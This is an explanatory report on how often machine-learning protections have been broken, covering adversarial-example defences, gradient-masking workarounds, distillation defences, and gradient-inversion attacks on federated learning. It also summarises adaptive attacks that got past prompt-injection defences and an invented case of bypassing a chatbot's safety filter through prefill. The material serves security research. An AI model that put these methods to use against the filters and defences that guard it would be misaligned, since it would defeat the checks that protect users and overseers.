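# How often protections built into machine learning systems have been broken

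## What counts as protection by design, and what counts as a break

Machine learning systems acquire their behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a programmer writes. The people who build them often claim *protection by design*, meaning that a system is private, traceable, robust or contained because of how it works, not because of how its users behave. Altering a chatbot's answers so that a copy trained on them performs badly counts as protection by design, but a clause in the terms of service against copying the answers does not, because it restrains only people who obey it.

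Researchers have attacked many such protections and published the results, so we can study how often the protections fail and how soon. The answer also matters for proposals for more advanced AI, some of which rely on an *alignment-by-architecture claim*, the claim that an AI system will stay safe or aligned (true to the aims its developers intended) because of its structure. Counting failures requires some agreement on what was claimed and what would refute it.

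### Models, weights and gradients

A *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the *weights*. *Training* means adjusting the weights on examples with known answers until the outputs come close to those answers. The *loss* is a number that measures how far off the outputs are. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. For a photograph of a dog, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave "dog" a probability of 0.1.

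The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, and each step usually lowers the loss a little. With weights w, step size η and loss L, one step replaces w with w − η∇L(w).

Attackers can use the same calculation. They keep the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the photograph's pixels to find the tiny changes that raise the loss fastest. Making those changes can often turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The altered photograph is an *adversarial example*, an input designed to make a model err.

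### Three strengths of claim

The strongest kind of claim is a theorem that no attack of a stated type can succeed under stated assumptions. For some image classifiers, researchers have proved that no change below a fixed size alters the answer on a particular set of test pictures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a proof gives no assurance about any other picture. Broader proofs also have limits. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes seL4, an operating system core of 8,700 lines of code. Its developers used 200,000 lines of proof to show, among other things, that attackers could not read protected information. The proof did not cover timing, and four years later came Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes to do its work.

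An experimental claim is weaker. It means only that the builders tried a number of attacks and few or none worked. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) calls this a "more fragile form of claim", because a later attack can reverse it. Antidistillation sampling is a defense supported by this kind of claim. In distillation, someone trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, which is a cheap way to copy the teacher's abilities. Antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's choice of words so that the answers remain useful to a reader but make poor training material. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. But the original tests covered only a copier who asks each question once and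 trains on the raw answers.

Some protections have neither a proof nor a test behind them, only an expectation based on how the system is built. Federated learning, for example, lets many phones train one shared model while their owners' data stays where it is; each phone works out changes to the model and sends only those. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for data that may be too sensitive or too bulky to collect in a data centre. In *Federated Learning*, Google's announcement of the method, McMahan and Ramage (2017) described phones that learn together "while keeping all the training data on device", and "all while ensuring privacy". Keeping the data on the phone ensures privacy only if whatever does leave the phone reveals nothing about the data. There is reason to doubt this in general, since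 Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that a finished model may leak information about its training data even if the training procedure kept that data confidential.

### Threat models and what the attacker knows

Calling a system "private" or "robust" means little without specifying the attacker. A *threat model* is the set of stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence itself, arguing that without one a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker with no limits could overwrite the weights, or replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat, and no classifier can be expected to resist that.

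Claims about adversarial examples therefore usually confine the attacker to small changes. If x is the original input, x′ the altered one and D a measure of distance, the condition is D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Under one common measure, ℓ∞, no pixel may change by more than ε. The limit is artificial, since a real attacker could rotate the picture instead, but Carlini and colleagues argue that it is exact enough to test and that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

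Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by what they know. *White-box* attackers know everything about the system, including its training data and internal design. *Black-box* attackers know little or nothing and can at most send inputs and look at outputs. *Grey-box* attackers fall in between; they might know the design but not the weights. Black-box access itself varies, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates attackers who see the model's probability scores from those who see only its final text. Access can also include *prefill*, an option highlighted by Libon and colleagues that lets a customer write the opening words of the model's reply. The Chinese developer DeepSeek offers prefill, while Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. A defence could therefore hold at one company and fail at another simply because only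 the second offers prefill.

Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the protection works. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, traces this rule to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held in 1883 that a military cipher must remain safe even if the enemy steals the whole system, so that only the key needs to stay secret. Claude Shannon, who later gave cryptography its theoretical basis, stated the rule as "the enemy knows the system".

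In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued that nobody can realistically keep the workings of a widely distributed system secret, and that many reviewers can examine an open design without weakening it. Carlini and colleagues hold that a machine learning defence may still keep a small secret, provided the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. A fixed random quantity that a model adds to every output fails this test, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

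A defence that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not true. Assuming that attackers know the system, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, therefore errs on the safe side, even though many real attackers know less and Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical kind.

### Static evaluation and adaptive attacks

A *static evaluation* tests a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. The two can give very different results, because known attacks were designed for older defences and may fail against a new one for superficial reasons. The standard example is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, but the inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker who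 understands this can find them by querying the model or using a different loss.

*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) measures how well a privacy defence holds up when attackers know about it. A tokenizer cuts text into the pieces, or tokens, that a language model reads, and its vocabulary can reveal which texts were used to build it. The defence removes the tokens that reveal this. Attackers are scored from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1, which is perfect. The defence lowered the score to 0.548 for an attacker who didn't know about the removal. Attackers who knew and switched to a different statistic raised it to 0.694.

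The gap is at least as wide for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in web pages or emails that a language model reads. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best static attack on each defence succeeded in 21.7% of attempts on average on one model, while the best adaptive attack succeeded in 41.8%. On a second model, the difference was 11.5 percentage points.

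Nasr and colleagues put more effort into their attacks, combining several kinds of automated search with a competition among more than 500 people. They got past 12 language model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The inventors had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The models and tasks differ from those in the prompt injection study, so the 41.8% and 90% figures are hard to compare, though the extra effort probably explains some of the difference. Even an adaptive test is limited by the skill and budget of the people who run it.

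### Why failed attacks never add up to soundness

Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". A claim that a system withstands a class of attacks means that every attack in the class fails, so one success refutes it. Confirming the claim by trial would mean trying every attack in the class, normally including some that nobody has thought of yet. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) states that people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure. A system without a known flaw may be sound, or it may have a flaw that nobody has found yet.

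Random testing does little to show that a system can withstand an attack. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing any failure, as Carlini and colleagues note. An attacker instead searches for an input that causes a failure, and may find one quickly if there is a gradient to follow.

Failed attacks are still evidence that a protection works, but they never prove it. If capable people who know the design have seriously tried to break it and failed, that is a much better reason to trust it than a clean result on an old list of attacks. A theorem covers every attack within its assumptions, but its guarantee depends on those assumptions, and some of them concern what attackers cannot do. Herley observes that a successful attack can expose a mistake in those assumptions as well.

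### The coding rule

We count a break only if it has been publicly demonstrated. We classify each break by whether the attacker stayed within the claimed threat model and by how much protection survived.

| Code | Attacker's powers | What the demonstration shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full break | Inside the claimed threat model | The protection gives little or none of what the claim promised |
| Partial break | Inside the claimed threat model | The protection is clearly weaker than the claim, but still does something |
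| Out-of-scope break | Include a power that the claim excluded | The protection fails, but the claim as worded survives |
| No known break | Not applicable | Nobody has publicly demonstrated a failure by the date of the count |

The separate code for out-of-scope breaks follows Carlini and colleagues. If a defence promises to resist changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, an attack that is small only under another measure is useful research but "is not a break of the defense". This rule favours narrow claims, because a defence that excludes enough attackers can never count as broken, so out-of-scope breaks should still be recorded.

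Claims of protection can also be too vague about what an attacker can do. Libon and colleagues found that evaluations of distillation defences mostly left this implicit. A claim that doesn't specify the attacker's powers doesn't exclude attacks that use knowledge of the design or anything ordinary users of the system can do.

Under this rule, Libon and colleagues partially broke antidistillation sampling within its original assumptions. Before training the student, they deleted the repetitive passages that antidistillation sampling tends to produce. This required no extra queries or insight into the defence, and the student's accuracy rose significantly above the original figure.

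*Time to break* is the time from the first public claim to the first public full or partial break; out-of-scope breaks do not count. A *cohort* is a set of protections chosen by a stated rule, and its *known break rate* is the share that researchers have publicly broken by a given date. This rate is a lower bound on the share they could break, and publication habits bias it in other ways.

An invented case helps test what counts as a break. In January a company announces a filter meant to stop its chatbot from giving dangerous instructions. Attacks succeed 90% of the time without the filter, and the company reports a 1% success rate with it, against "anyone who can send the chatbot a message". In June a research group gets past the filter 45% of the time by using prefill, a feature that lets every paying customer write the start of the chatbot's reply. The company objects that a prefilled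 reply is not a message.

The objection fails because the announcement did not exclude prefill and ordinary customers have it, so the attack is inside the threat model. The 45% success rate is far above the promised 1% but only half of what attackers achieve without the filter, so the attack counts as a partial break, with a time to break of five months. At 85% it would have been a full break. If the company had stated in January that the protection applied only with prefill switched off, the same attack would have been out of scope. If the company withdraws prefill in July, the attack still counts as a partial break of the January claim. The altered system is a new claim, with its time to break measured separately.

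## Image classifiers hardened against adversarial examples

Researchers have tried to defend against adversarial examples more often than against almost any other weakness in machine learning. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini counted more than nine thousand papers on adversarial examples in about ten years. He opened with a photograph of a cat, which a leading classifier recognised with 88% confidence. After a change too slight for people to notice, the classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence.

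Most of the tests use one of three public collections of labelled pictures. MNIST has handwritten digits and is the easiest. CIFAR-10 has tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, frog and truck, so random guessing scores 10%. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter every picture within a set limit.

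### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let f be the classifier, x a picture, y its correct label and L the loss. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The usual bound for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each one by at most 8 levels.

The standard method is *projected gradient descent*. It starts from a small random change and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The attack moves each colour value a small step α in the harmful direction, cuts back any value that has strayed outside the bound, and repeats:

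δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

If its gradient stays positive, a colour value of 120 rises in steps of 2 levels to 128 and then stops.

Such small changes can do so much harm because their effects add up across many values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. Suppose, as an invented example, that the loss changes linearly with each value, with a slope of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value moves by 8/255 in the harmful direction, the loss rises by 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.05, or about 4.8, which is enough to cut the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to below 0.01. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the loss by less than 0.1, so ordinary noise rarely fools a classifier that a directed attack defeats easily.

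### How a defence can hide the gradient

Gradient masking makes a gradient-based search for adversarial examples fail without removing the examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the term *obfuscated gradients* for masking that results from how a defence works, and found three forms of it.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. If a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before classification, the output changes in jumps. Between jumps the gradient is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow, although a slightly larger change to the picture would still reach the next jump. *Stochastic gradients* come from defences that alter the picture or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw misleads the attacker about the next. *Vanishing or exploding gradients* arise when a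 defence runs the picture through a very long chain of computation, and the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control as the attack computes it backwards through the chain.

Athalye and colleagues found ways to attack defences that rely on rounding, randomness or long chains of computation. For rounding, they run the real defence forwards but compute the gradient as if the defence were a smooth function of similar shape. Rounding barely changes a picture, so they can often ignore it when computing the gradient. They handle randomness by averaging the gradient over many draws, and long chains by restating the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

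A careful tester can also spot signs of obfuscated gradients in the results of attacks. An attack that takes many small steps should succeed more often than a one-step attack, and an attacker who sees the weights should do at least as well as one who does not. With no limit on the change, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can simply replace the picture. If a result violates any of these rules, the attack is probably flawed, and the defence may not have made the classifier any more robust.

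### Defensive distillation, 2015 to 2017

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, worried about cars that fail to recognise other vehicles and machines that read too large a sum on a cheque. Their defence changes the last stage of a classifier. A network computes a score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

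pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The *temperature* T is normally 1, and a higher value brings the probabilities closer together. Defensive distillation trains one network at a high temperature, then uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature. T is set back to 1 when the second network is put into use.

The inventors reported that the defense cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They attributed the gain to gradients shrinking by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Their threat model allowed the attacker access to the trained network, including its weights.

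Training divides the network's scores by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88, and a small change in either score visibly changes that probability. If both scores are multiplied by 100, the second class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working at ordinary precision rounds to zero. Small changes in the scores then have no effect on the computed probabilities, so the gradients vanish. The boundary between the classes does not move, because it lies where the two scores are equal.

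Carlini and Wagner (2016) published the first break in July 2016, eight months after the claim, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. It was a full break within the claimed threat model. They divided the scores by T again before computing the gradient and made two other minor changes to the existing attack. The modified attack made the network classify 96.4% of MNIST pictures as a digit of the attacker's choice, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an unprotected network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed more pixels. The comparison is slightly unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it shows no sign of protection.

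Within days, the inventors published *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016), which showed that the defence also cut a second known attack's success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to under 1.5%. The evaluation was static and did not test the attack that had just succeeded. In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three more attacks that succeeded every time on networks with and without distillation.

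In May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped invent defensive distillation, wrote in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that the defence "can now be evaded" and gave gradient masking as one reason. They said attackers could also build adversarial examples on an undefended copy and use them against the defended network. They proposed a variant that assigns suspicious images to a separate class, tested it on MNIST, and called the evaluation preliminary.

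### Ten detectors

Other researchers had meanwhile given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect them instead, on the theory that they differ statistically from natural images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took ten detection methods from seven papers of the previous year and broke all of them, both with and without access to the network's internals. This mainly required choosing a loss for each detector so that the search would fool both it and the classifier. Many of the detectors missed even adversarial examples from attackers who did not know a detector was there.

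The detectors failed for a more basic reason than a hidden gradient. Their inventors had studied adversarial examples produced by existing attacks and mistaken quirks of those attacks for properties of all adversarial examples.

### The ICLR 2018 papers

Athalye and colleagues chose their targets by a stated rule, so their study is harder to dismiss than these early cases, which could be explained as the mistakes of a young field or as easy targets. From the papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, they selected every defence that claimed white-box robustness without a proof.

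The conference slides of Athalye and colleagues give a total of 13 defence papers, nine of which met the study's rule for inclusion. The written study names only three of the excluded papers. Two had proofs, as randomized smoothing later did, and the third claimed to resist only black-box attackers. Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* also puts four papers out of scope, so the total of 13 is probably right, though the fourth excluded paper remains unnamed.

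The results below are for the nine defences, each tested under its own threat model. Where a defence's inventors proposed combining it with adversarial training, the figure is for the defence alone.

| Defence | How it works | Pictures | Accuracy left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% | Full break |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | ImageNet | 0% | Full break |
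| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% | Full break |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% | Full break |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags pictures at unusual distances from their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% | Full break |
| PixelDefend | Shifts the picture towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 9% | Full break |
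| Defense-GAN | Swaps the picture for a similar one from an image generator | MNIST | 55% | Partial break |
| Adversarial training | Trains the network on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% | Claim held |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds adversarial examples made against an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% | Claim held |

All seven broken defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Several of their inventors had nearly discovered this themselves. The inventors of random resizing measured 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging over the random choices reduced accuracy to zero. The inventors of PixelDefend had claimed 46% accuracy and ruled out an attack through the whole system because its gradients vanished. The pruning defence was tested only against a single-step attack.

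Thermometer encoding's inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, which is considerably lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the researchers whose methods they had tested. Those who had proposed the input transformations replied that one of them, which rebuilds pictures from clean patches, might hold up better against an attacker who lacked full details of the process. Those who had proposed the dimensionality measure said they had never meant it as a defence, although they had argued that it was hard to evade. Excluding this measure changes the known break rate only slightly, from seven in nine to six in eight.

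### Thirteen defences whose inventors had tried to break them

Researchers quickly responded with better testing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 to see whether defences had improved too.

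They chose papers that were accepted at one of three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS) and clearly illustrated some idea. When two defences rested on the same idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported on every defence they had initially selected, including any that proved difficult.

The attacks at least partly broke all thirteen defences, and left most no more robust than a baseline model. The attackers needed no new techniques. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that the work had taken two months and that ten of the thirteen papers had already included an adaptive attack. These attacks were too weak. Some inventors had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search would have missed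 adversarial examples.

One of the thirteen defenses, k-winners-take-all, was designed to hide its gradient. At each layer the network keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the picture can alter which values are kept and make the output jump. More often, the inventors had argued at length that their defenses did not hide gradients. Carlini concluded that all of these defenses did.

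Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the inventors before publishing and offered them code or adversarial examples to check. Twelve of the thirteen groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Their agreement rules out the suspicion that the attackers had tested faulty copies of the defenses.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, but this is a poor estimate of how often published defences fail, because they picked the papers for variety and interest. They also counted any clear drop below the claimed accuracy as a success, and they allowed that some of the underlying techniques might still have merit. Still, the result shows that surviving an adaptive attack by its own inventors is weak evidence that a defence works, even after expert reviewers have accepted the paper.

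### Sabre, 2024

By 2024, detailed public guides to testing such defences were available, including one published by Carlini and colleagues in 2019. In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences, accepted a paper by Diallo and Patras on Sabre, a defence that filters noise out of a picture before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Diallo and Patras claimed that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

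In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found that a paper proposing one such defense reported results no correct test could produce. On a set of spoken commands, the system's accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under attack. In another test, its accuracy was 92.66% even though the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier could do better than guess.

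The cause was a fault in the test code, which replaced the filter's true gradient with a crude estimate even though the true gradient was usable. Carlini corrected one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. He released this result on 6 May 2024, the same month as the conference.

Three rounds of repair followed. The inventors acknowledged the break but added a step that rounds colour values, which they said had always been part of the defence but was too minor to describe. Their rounding step had a gradient that pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini bypassed it with one more line of code and reached 100% attack success on CIFAR-10, though on a network he had trained himself. In late May the inventors released a third version with their own trained network, and his attack reduced its accuracy to 0% the same day.

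The fourth version, of 4 June, dropped the rounding. The inventors' own attack now raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100%. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient improved accuracy, going the other way should reduce it. He negated the step size, and accuracy dropped to 4%. His talk shows what appears to be the same attack, in which a one-character change reduces a classifier's accuracy from 92% on clean images to about 5%.

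The inventors replied that they had understood "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each picture. They considered designing an attack against Sabre itself to be future work, and said that attacks that do not use gradients were outside their threat model. Their paper had stated no such limits and had called Sabre "virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks", so this was a full break. Carlini also pointed out that anyone able to compute a gradient can ignore it. He sent the inventors his adversarial examples for the fourth version, but they had not agreed to check them when he wrote.

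A more popular family of defences collapsed in a similar way in 2025. These defences use diffusion models, image generators that work by removing noise, to strip out whatever the attacker added. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Kassis and colleagues showed that earlier tests had computed the gradient through the generator incorrectly and had sampled too few of its random runs. With both errors corrected, measured robustness fell sharply, even when the defence ran several times and took a majority vote.

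### Adversarial training and its costs

Adversarial training survived every round of this, and it does nothing to hide the gradient. The version that Madry and colleagues presented at ICLR 2018 chooses the weights θ to solve a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part is the attack described earlier, which holds the weights fixed and finds the worst permitted change to each picture. The outer part is ordinary training on the altered pictures with their correct labels. In practice, the computer attacks a batch of pictures for about ten steps, updates the weights so that the network classifies those altered pictures correctly, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights.

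The attacks of Athalye and colleagues succeeded on many pictures, but no more often than Madry and colleagues had allowed for. The network kept about 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the original tests had shown none of the signs of a hidden gradient. The claim held partly because it was modest, since an attacker could still fool the network more than half the time. The same is true of cascade adversarial training, which kept 15% accuracy when its inventors had claimed only 16%.

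The method requires much more computation and makes the network less accurate on clean pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that with a ten-step attack each training step takes nine times as much computation as usual. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, under the usual bound, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. On ImageNet the loss was 8.5 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of clean pictures correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes almost thirteen times as many mistakes on them.

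The protection covers little beyond the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways. In a larger test described by Talluri, Dai and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. When the attacker could pick the most damaging of these attacks, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. These breaks are out of scope because the claims covered only one kind of change.

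### The slowdown on CIFAR-10

After so many faulty tests, researchers wanted one that defenders could not easily get wrong. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and leaves no settings for the tester to choose. One of the four uses no gradients, which helps expose defences that hide them. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and, as Talluri recounts, measured lower accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

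The public leaderboard *RobustBench* scores models with AutoAttack. Its founders also invite adaptive attacks, in case defenders start to tailor their models to AutoAttack. The scores are upper limits on robustness, because a stronger attack could lower them. Talluri cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models.

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily up to 2020. Carlini remarked that one could almost have drawn a line through the results and expected about 90% by 2024. The record in 2023 was 71.07%. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in April 2024 with a larger network and 300 million synthetic training images.

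Two months later, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a step to that network without retraining it. The step replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit. Robust accuracy rose to 75.28%. Because the step passes back no gradient for the values it replaces, this last gain needs adaptive testing more than the rest of the score does.

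The record of 75.28% still stood in July 2026, when Bunzel counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard under the usual bound. None had been published after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, perhaps because the paper leaves out the modified version, but that network also dates from 2024.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out whether more computing power would restart progress. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted the results to a formula:

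loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains however large the network becomes. When the team converted the loss into accuracy, the formula predicted a ceiling of about 90%. Getting close to that ceiling would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The team's best model took a little over 10²¹ operations.

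The researchers then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that humans would also score about 90% on the full test, because the attack had changed roughly one picture in ten so much that its original label no longer fitted. A perfect score would therefore require agreeing with labels that people reject. The best classifier is about 15 points short of human performance, and the fitted formula implies that closing this gap by scale alone would take an impractical amount of compute.

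## Federated learning and the privacy of data that stays on the device

Federated learning aims to protect the people whose data trains a model by keeping that data on their devices. Google first tried it in Gboard, its Android keyboard, where phones trained a model on whether their owners tapped a suggested search. People also type passwords and private messages on a keyboard, and their privacy depends on how much an outsider could work out from the model changes each phone sends.

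### Federated averaging

The standard training method is *federated averaging*. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Federated Learning of Deep Networks using Model Averaging*, the first version of their paper, described rounds of four steps:

1. The server picks a random share of the phones and sends them the current weights.
2. Each phone splits its own examples into small batches and runs ordinary gradient descent on them, going through its data one or more times.
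3. Each phone sends its new weights back.
4. The server averages the weights it receives and starts the next round from the result.

Phones with more data count for more in the average. If phone k holds n_k of the n examples and ends with weights w_k, the new shared weights are

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Suppose a phone with 100 examples ends with a value of 0.2 for some weight, and a phone with 300 examples ends with 0.6. The new value is (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.5.

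The local work is meant to reduce communication. A phone with 600 examples that uses batches of ten and goes through its data five times takes 300 steps before it sends anything. Reaching 99% accuracy on handwritten digits took 20 rounds this way, compared with 626 when each phone took one step per round on all its data.

In the simpler version, where each phone takes a single training step, the server can subtract the new weights from the old ones and divide by the step size to get the exact gradient computed on that phone's data. Most of the privacy attacks below start from such a gradient.

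### The claim and its hedges

McMahan and colleagues argued that a phone should send only what the model needs, and that there is no reason to keep an update on the server after using it. They called federated learning "strictly preferable to directly logging the raw data to a central server".

They also said the protection was weak when a model has a separate input for every word, because the non-zero entries in the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They considered the sum of many gradients from an image network a harder target, "though attacks are still possible". For truly sensitive data, they pointed to differential privacy, which adds random noise to provably limit what anyone can learn about one person.

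Google's April 2017 announcement promised privacy but left out most of these hedges. In it, McMahan and Ramage wrote that the server averages updates immediately and doesn't store them individually. They described a cryptographic protocol to hide each phone's update, but Google had not yet put it into production. They did not say which attackers the privacy claim covered, so under the coding rule it includes protection against a server operator who reads the updates as they arrive.

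### How an update reveals its input

Take the simplest part of a network, a single linear unit with inputs x, weights w and an added constant b, known as the bias. Its output is z = w·x + b. Let e be the error, meaning how fast the loss rises as z rises. The gradients are then

∂L/∂w = e · x  and  ∂L/∂b = e

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns the input x. If the input is (3, 5) and the error is 0.2, the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.0) and the bias gradient is 0.2. Anyone who sees both gradients can compute 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and 1.0 / 0.2 = 5.

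Averaging gradients over several records blends the records. If a second record, (7, 1), has an error of 0.6, its weight gradient is (4.2, 0.6) and its bias gradient is 0.6. The averages over both records are (2.4, 0.8) and 0.4, and division now gives (6, 2). This is a mixture of one quarter of the first record and three quarters of the second, because the second had three times the error. An attacker would therefore recover a record almost unchanged if its error were much larger than the others. A layer with many units also gives the attacker many different mixtures of the same records, which makes them easier to separate.

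Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved a general version of the single-record result. In any network, the gradients determine the input to a fully connected layer, where every unit receives every input, as long as at least one error in that layer is not zero. If the network consists only of such layers, an attacker can reconstruct the original data. Image networks usually have a fully connected layer only at the end, so the division gives the attacker only the network's internal summary of the picture.

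That last layer also reveals the label. With the usual loss, the error for each class is the probability the network gave it, minus one if the class is correct, so only the correct class has a negative error. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, used this to read the correct label from the gradients with certainty.

### The first reconstructions

To recover whole pictures from deep networks, attackers search for them. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, started from random noise x′ and a random label y′, computed the gradient that this invented example would produce, and compared it with the real one. They then adjusted the invented example to shrink the difference:

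minimise over x′, y′: ‖∇L(x′, y′) − ∇L(x, y)‖²

As the attack's gradients approached the real ones, its reconstructed data approached the private data. It recovered images of digits, small photographs and faces almost pixel for pixel. It also recovered three sentences from a conference website that the researchers had fed to BERT, a language model. The text was nearly complete after 30 rounds of adjustment.

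The conditions made the attack easier. The networks were untrained, with random weights, and Zhu and colleagues replaced some of the networks' components with smoother ones so that the search would work. The search handled at most eight pictures at a time, each no larger than 64 × 64 pixels.

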